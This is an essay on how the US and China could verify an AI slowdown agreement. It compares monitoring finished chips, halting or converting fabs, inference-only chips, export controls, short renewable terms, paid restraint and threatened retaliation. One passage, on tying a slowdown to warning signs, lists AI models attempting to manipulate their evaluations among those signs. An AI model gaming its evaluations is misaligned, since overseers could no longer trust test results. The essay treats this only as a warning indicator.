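Monitors cannot directly observe a rival's yields and engineering skill, so some researchers and officials look for arrangements in which State A could misjudge State B's industrial progress and still be reasonably safe. A could monitor only finished chips, stop production, withhold chipmaking tools, keep the agreement short, pay B for restraint, or threaten to punish growth. Each option would still require A to verify something, but the options differ greatly in what A would need to know and how much harm a mistake would do.

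### Watching the chips and leaving the factories alone

The lightest arrangement would put no limit on the chip industry. B could build any number of fabs, provided that every AI chip went to a monitored data center and was used only for permitted work. Inspectors would count chips at the packaging plants, track them to the data centers and check how B used them. They could ignore yields, toolmakers and engineers. AI Frontiers favors a version in which auditors compare chipmakers' production and sales records with the chips each country declared.

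*The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, judges that new chips are considerably easier to track than chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten infer that if inspectors tracked every new chip, they would have to search for hidden clusters only once, when the agreement began.

While the agreement held, A could badly misjudge B's capacity without harm, but it could not safely miss many chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that checks on chip use cover only monitored chips, and that running a finished model takes relatively few chips. A state could therefore use AI models for forbidden research in a secret data center much too small for a frontier training run.

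If B ended the agreement, A would know from monitoring that a breakout had begun but would have little time to respond. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. If B had a million similar chips in monitored data centers and could link them efficiently, it could repeat that run about two weeks after expelling the inspectors. In the earlier worked example, B would legally own 18.8 million H100-equivalents after five years of 60 percent growth.

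*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer whose computing power keeps growing while it pauses, so that it can catch up afterwards. Even then, an early pause can be worthwhile. In one scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.03 to the total hazard, because the developer keeps its current model for longer, but removes 0.20 later. Pauses that start after month 12.8 increase the risk. The result assumes that the danger of each advance rises only in proportion to the speed of development. If it rises faster, the rush after the pause could add risk. The pause also uses up a year of the developer's lead, which a government facing a growing rival might not want to give up.

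### Halting production

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Canadian legislators that governments could get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. According to the record on openparliament.ca, he called this more robust than technical verification and said governments should stop building and maintaining the factories. Because governments have this option, he said, it is false that China will build superintelligent AI if the United States does not, a claim American opponents of a slowdown often make.

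Krueger gives more detail in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*. Governments would buy out the companies and pay a generous price to anyone who handed in unregistered chips. Countries would check each other's compliance, and might have to watch people who had worked in the industry in case they set up in secret elsewhere. He thinks the plan will become less effective every year, as chipmaking technology spreads and more chips go into use. *We need a hardware moratorium now* also calls for a halt, because fabs, unlike data centers, are hard to hide.

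A closed fab is the easiest part of the chip industry to verify. It gives off no heat, takes no deliveries and employs almost nobody, so satellites could do much of the monitoring. If the fab stayed open for other products, inspectors would have to sample what it made. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the website of a book by two MIRI researchers, describes such checks as feasible.

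Converting a fab would slow B's progress much less than closing it, because engineers who switched to phone processors would keep improving their yields. To prevent this, the halt would have to close every fab that could make AI chips, including those that supply phones and cars. Krueger accepts this and thinks that reversing a decade of progress in AI hardware would deprive consumers of little except AI. But ASML was shipping machines capable of 7 nm production by about 2015, so going back ten years would still leave China with most of the machines that worry the US government.

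A halt also makes secret production more valuable. Ten unregistered lithography machines could support roughly 600,000 H100-equivalents a year, which hardly matters while A is making 10 million a year but would be the world's only new supply if A made none. If chips last five years and the halt does too, all of A's original 30 million chips would have worn out by the end, and B would have 3 million secret ones. A cap that let both countries replace old chips would avoid this, but inspectors would then have to count chips accurately instead of checking that a building is empty.

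### Producing chips that cannot train

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a compromise they call a hardwired pause. Fabs would switch from making chips that can train new frontier models to making "inference-only" chips, which can run finished models but are impractical for training. The pause would last about ten years, and countries would phase out their older chips as the new ones arrived. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who worked on the proposal with Fithian, told Nautilus that an inference-only chip restricts certain operations that training needs. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by some of the researchers, describes an extreme version in which the chip has one approved model built into its circuits.

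Inspectors would have to check each chip design, confirm that fabs were making only approved designs, and monitor the older chips until they were gone. Fithian concedes that the tools for monitoring those chips are still in development. He thinks the pause could work despite their flaws because only cheating on a huge scale would matter, and he says all of China has less hardware than OpenAI.

Inference-only chips are a good answer to secret training, but they don't limit industrial growth. A fab needs the same skills and machines to make them as to make ordinary AI chips, so B could expand its fabs for ten years and then switch to ordinary chips by changing the masks. B would still have to wait for its fabs to make those chips before it could train anything. The table assumes that, as in the earlier example, B's capacity grows by 60 percent a year for five years unless stated otherwise,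 and that its fabs keep expanding even when they make other products.

| Arrangement | Chips B could train with on leaving (H100-equivalents) | What B could then make in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Industry free, chips monitored | 18.8 million | 10.5 million |
| No AI chips, but fabs stay open | At most 3 million | 10.5 million |
| Inference-only chips, old chips gone | None | 10.5 million |
| Advanced fabs closed | At most 3 million | None until they reopen |
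| Industry free, agreement lasts two years | 5.6 million | 2.6 million |

With inference-only chips, B would need about 21 months of production to reach the stock it would have had on the first day if its industry had been unrestricted. A could use that time to restart its own production, but both countries would then be racing.

### Withholding tools and computing power

Export controls don't require inspectors in China or China's agreement. The United States would have to know what its own and its allies' companies shipped, and stop buyers from passing the goods on. It wouldn't need to know Chinese yields as long as foreign machines limited how much China could make. Nick Brown and Saif Khan favor this approach because they consider lithography machines the hardest chipmaking tools for China to replace.

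The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would restrict exports of immersion DUV machines and the servicing of machines already in China. Brown told ChinaTalk that current rules still let China buy a model good enough for 7 nm logic and older kinds of HBM. Each machine costs $60–80 million. At the recent rate of 90 a year, China would add 450 during a five-year agreement, more than doubling its current total. The bill would achieve little unless the Netherlands cooperated or gave in to pressure.

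In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule on AI chips, which Chris McGuire examines in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*. To reduce smuggling, the rule requires licenses for AI chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have AI chips made at foreign fabs such as TSMC's, and it limits how much computing power they can rent. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad supplied two-fifths of China's AI computing power. The rental limit does not apply inside the United States, so Chinese companies might rent in Northern Virginia instead of Malaysia.

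*Recursive Self-Denial* (Rhodium Group, 2026) estimates what such controls could achieve. It compares a transactional policy, in which Chinese companies rent American computing power through large American cloud companies, with strict enforcement against rentals, smuggling and chip sales. The table gives the projected 2030 ratio of computing power in the United States to all the computing power Chinese firms could use.

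| US policy | If China's chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict controls give the United States a larger advantage whether Chinese production grows slowly or fast. But strict controls with fast Chinese growth produce the same advantage as a transactional policy with slow growth. Uncertainty about Chinese production changes the result by a factor of more than three under strict controls, compared with less than two under the transactional policy. Under strict controls, the American advantage would therefore depend even more on Chinese production, the quantity Washington finds hardest to observe. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy between the two.

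Critics say export controls encourage the industry they are meant to hold back. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* concludes that the Biden-era restrictions "turbocharged" China's push for self-reliance. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* grants that they bought time, but argues that they also produced a separate Chinese industry beyond Western influence. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* doubts that selling chips would have prevented this, since China already depends on American chips and still invests heavily in its own. Recent events support that doubt, as Beijing discouraged companies from buying American chips even after Washington offered them. Controls probably sped up the Chinese industry, but lifting them now is unlikely to slow it much.

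Controls also deprive the United States of information. The MATCH Act, for example, would send home many of the ASML crews who work in Chinese fabs. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a column republished by Hindustan Times, makes a similar argument about rented computing power, which it says drew Chinese customers away from Chinese fabs and gave Washington a possible view of the data going in and out of data centers in friendly countries. Under an agreement, the supposed loophole that lets Chinese customers rent computing power in Northern Virginia might even be welcome, because American officials could watch Chinese training runs there and shut them down.

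A cutoff would also weaken Washington's bargaining position, because it could no longer threaten to impose one. It could offer to lift the cutoff, but that offer would matter less to a Chinese fab that had learned to do without ASML.

### Short terms and limits that adjust

A could also agree to short terms and reassess B's growth at each renewal. In the worked example, suppose the agreement lasted two years instead of five. B would have 5.4 million H100-equivalents if its output grew by 40 percent a year and 5.6 million if it grew by 60 percent. A's lead would be about 9 to 1 in both cases. After five years, A's lead would be 5.7 to 1 at the slower growth rate and 4.3 to 1 at the faster one. With short terms, A needs a rough measurement at each renewal instead of a reliable forecast.

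In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes tying a slowdown to warning signs instead of fixed dates. The two governments would agree in advance on the signs and on which development steps would slow or stop when they appeared. The signs could include unusual growth in computing power, AI taking over more AI research, and attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations. Wagman considers perfect verification impossible, and would settle for making cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that each side is better off complying.

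Limits could also be tied to measured capacity. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* argues that American chip sales to China should depend on the quality of China's own chips and preserve America's advantage in computing power, which it puts at 9 or 12 to 1. An agreement could set production quotas the same way.

A can adjust better when it has more accurate measurements, but these take time. Suppose that inspectors can estimate B's annual output with a typical error of 10 percent, and that A may suspend the agreement if output grows by more than 50 percent a year. After one year, A would wrongly suspend the agreement 31 percent of the time if the true growth rate was 40 percent, and wrongly continue it 32 percent of the time if the true rate was 60 percent. After three years, both errors would be below 9 percent, but a two-year agreement would have expired by then. Without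 inspectors, the errors would be much larger.

Adjustable limits also give B reasons to distort the measurements. B would want to hide new fabs if growth triggered a suspension, and to build more fabs if quotas rose with capacity. Either country could leave at each renewal date, so both might spend the term preparing for the agreement to end. Fearon's commitment problem would return at each renewal, when B would be a little stronger than before.

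### Paying for restraint

The United States has already allowed AI chip sales to China on special terms. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman 2026, *A Strategy of Extraction*). In January 2026 it set conditions for sales of the H200, a stronger Nvidia chip: testing in the United States, a 25 percent tariff, and a cap on volume at half of American sales (Esposito and Sergi 2026, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*).

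That cap could allow as many as 2 million H200s, according to AI Frontiers. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but performs about the same number of operations, so 2 million would raise China's computing power from 2.8 million H100-equivalents, ChinaTalk's April estimate, to 4.8 million. In *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, Phillips-Robins (2025) recommended releasing the chips slowly and using each shipment as leverage. He added that Trump seemed to have won nothing from China in return for the decision to sell.

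Under a slowdown agreement, A could supply B with chips in return for something such as access to Chinese packaging plants. A would know exactly how many chips it had delivered, and would only have to check that B had kept its promise. Mistakes would do little harm if the shipments were small. If A shipped 100,000 chips a quarter and trusted B for one quarter too long, it would lose at most 100,000 chips, which would add less than 4 percent to China's current stock.

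But B may not want the chips. Beijing has indicated that it will approve H200 purchases only in exceptional cases, according to Esposito and Sergi. Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, a newsletter article, reports that China wants looser export controls and has asked for access to HBM. Both would help its industry much more than finished chips would, especially HBM, because memory limits Huawei's output.

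HBM might still be better for A to offer B than lithography machines. A lithography machine can make chips for a decade or more, whereas if A stopped delivering HBM, B would be left with no new production capacity. Foreign HBM would also reduce the pressure on CXMT's customers to use CXMT's HBM. If B relied on foreign HBM, A could keep using the suppliers' records to estimate how many HBM-based AI chips B was making. Renting computing power to B would be even safer for A because B would never possess the hardware, but B would value it less for the same reason.

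### Threatening retaliation

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" and to give it up in exchange for both countries slowing down. Such a threat could bring China into negotiations, and a similar one could sustain an agreement afterwards.

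To see how much verification a threat would replace, suppose that B gains *G* from secretly expanding and loses *L* if A catches it, which happens with probability *p*. B does better to comply if:

*p × L > (1 − p) × G*

In the earlier example of a hidden fab, the chance of exposure within a year was 65 percent if B imported its tools and 39 percent if B made its own. In the first case, a penalty slightly larger than half of B's gain would be enough to deter B. In the second, the penalty would have to be more than one and a half times the gain. A larger penalty can therefore make up for weaker monitoring, but it has to be nearly three times as large once B no longer needs imports, and by then A would also have fewer imports to cut off.

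Supporters think the United States has plenty to threaten a rival with. McFaul, in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, argues that China depends on the world economy more than the United States depends on China's economy. AI Frontiers lists export controls, sabotage of key suppliers and cyberattacks on training runs as ways to slow a rival that refused inspections.

The recent record is less encouraging. China retaliated against Trump's tariffs in 2025 and he backed down, as GZERO Media recounts. The November 2026 rule also appeared calibrated not to antagonize Beijing too much. ChinaTalk suggests that a gradual, long-term restriction on lithography would be less likely to provoke another crisis over rare earths, the metals whose supply China dominates. But gradual pressure is a weak deterrent because it gives the target time to adapt.

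A threat also needs a specific trigger. If the agreement allowed new fabs, A would have no violation to punish. If A threatened to retaliate once B's output passed a certain level, A would still have to measure that output, and it might punish B for growth that had not occurred.

### What China would have to verify

Most of these proposals come from Americans and concern China's chip industry, but the American side has the larger industry. China would need to verify it much more precisely than the United States would need to verify China's. A 5 percent error in estimating the American chip stock is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than all the Chinese-designed chips in China. Concealing 1 percent of Nvidia's output this year would hide 230,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of what Huawei will make.

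Chinese inspectors would also have to work in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, where Washington cannot order factories to admit them. Beijing claims Taiwan as its own territory, so Taipei might refuse Chinese inspectors for reasons unrelated to chips. However, Nvidia and TSMC publish audited accounts, so China would start with better information about them than the United States has about Huawei.

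The burden on each country depends on the agreement's design. If governments monitored only chips, both countries would face the same rules, although America has far more chips to inspect. A halt in chip production would deprive Nvidia of 23 million H100-equivalents a year and Huawei of fewer than one million, and Krueger expects the United States to be the main obstacle to it. It would also freeze China's computing power at perhaps a tenth of America's or less, and Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject such a permanent second place. If the agreement allowed only inference chips, China would have to be sure that American designs had no hidden ability to train models. Export controls would give China nothing to verify, because they place no limit on the United States.

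### Positions in Washington and Beijing

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, rejects a slowdown agreement. He told Fox News that, unlike in the Cold War, "we don't have trust and we can't verify." He said China had already refused to slow down and that restraint would let China win the whole contest, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

AI Frontiers argues, by contrast, that human inspectors inside AI companies could provide enough verification for many years of delay while engineers built better tools. In this view, only political will is missing, and both countries could find it quickly if AI threatened them.

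The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Sacks's claim is too strong for large training runs and finished-chip production, which inspectors could check if governments let them in. It is much more accurate for yields, toolmakers and future growth. AI Frontiers makes a strong case about what AI companies do, but says little about what a rival's fabs might make in five years.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests that the United States could avoid the dispute by slowing down alone. It estimates that Chinese AI models are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese developers couldn't learn from American releases. If American companies slowed down or held back their models, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, so the United States might keep its lead without any agreement to verify. The argument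 is about models, though, and Chinese fabs would keep growing regardless of what American AI companies released.

Chinese officials and commentators object to the slowdown proposals themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down and for the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. China's Foreign Ministry called this fearmongering, and the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook." Ma Jihua, a telecom industry expert, said American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running," in a Global Times article that Sputnik republished as *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China Before It Closes* (2026). Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the safety argument a cover for companies whose enormous investments had not given them a decisive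 lead.

This reading has some basis beyond propaganda. Amodei wrote openly that the United States should slow China's progress, and also that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* adds that China is closing the gap in AI models and building power plants much faster than the United States. If China agreed to slow down now, it would accept a limit on its progress just as its advantages were becoming clearer. The Cold War precedent doesn't reassure Beijing either. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a columnist recalls telling a Chinese counterpart how long nuclear coordination had taken, and the counterpart replying that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

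Kendra Schaefer, a China technology analyst, argues in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes the risks of AI seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, supports a dialogue on AI. The Associated Press reported that a social media account linked to Chinese state media set the condition that the United States first show that safety rules bind its own AI companies.

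These positions could leave no room for an agreement that covers chip factories. China may refuse any limit on an industry it is building to escape American pressure, and the United States may refuse any agreement that lets that industry catch up while American companies hold back. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander of the Brookings Institution would keep export controls out of the safety talks, according to a summary of *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*. Leaving them out might help the two countries agree on testing methods or incident reporting, but it would be harder to sustain in an agreement that slowed American companies, because Congress would want to know what China was building in the meantime.

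Both governments might accept a first term of about two years that monitored chips but didn't limit fabs. China could keep building fabs, and the United States would lose little of its lead even if it had misjudged the growth rate. The dispute over fabs would resurface when they negotiated a renewal. By then China would have more fabs, and the United States would have two years of inspection records from packaging plants and data centers, but none from inside the fabs.
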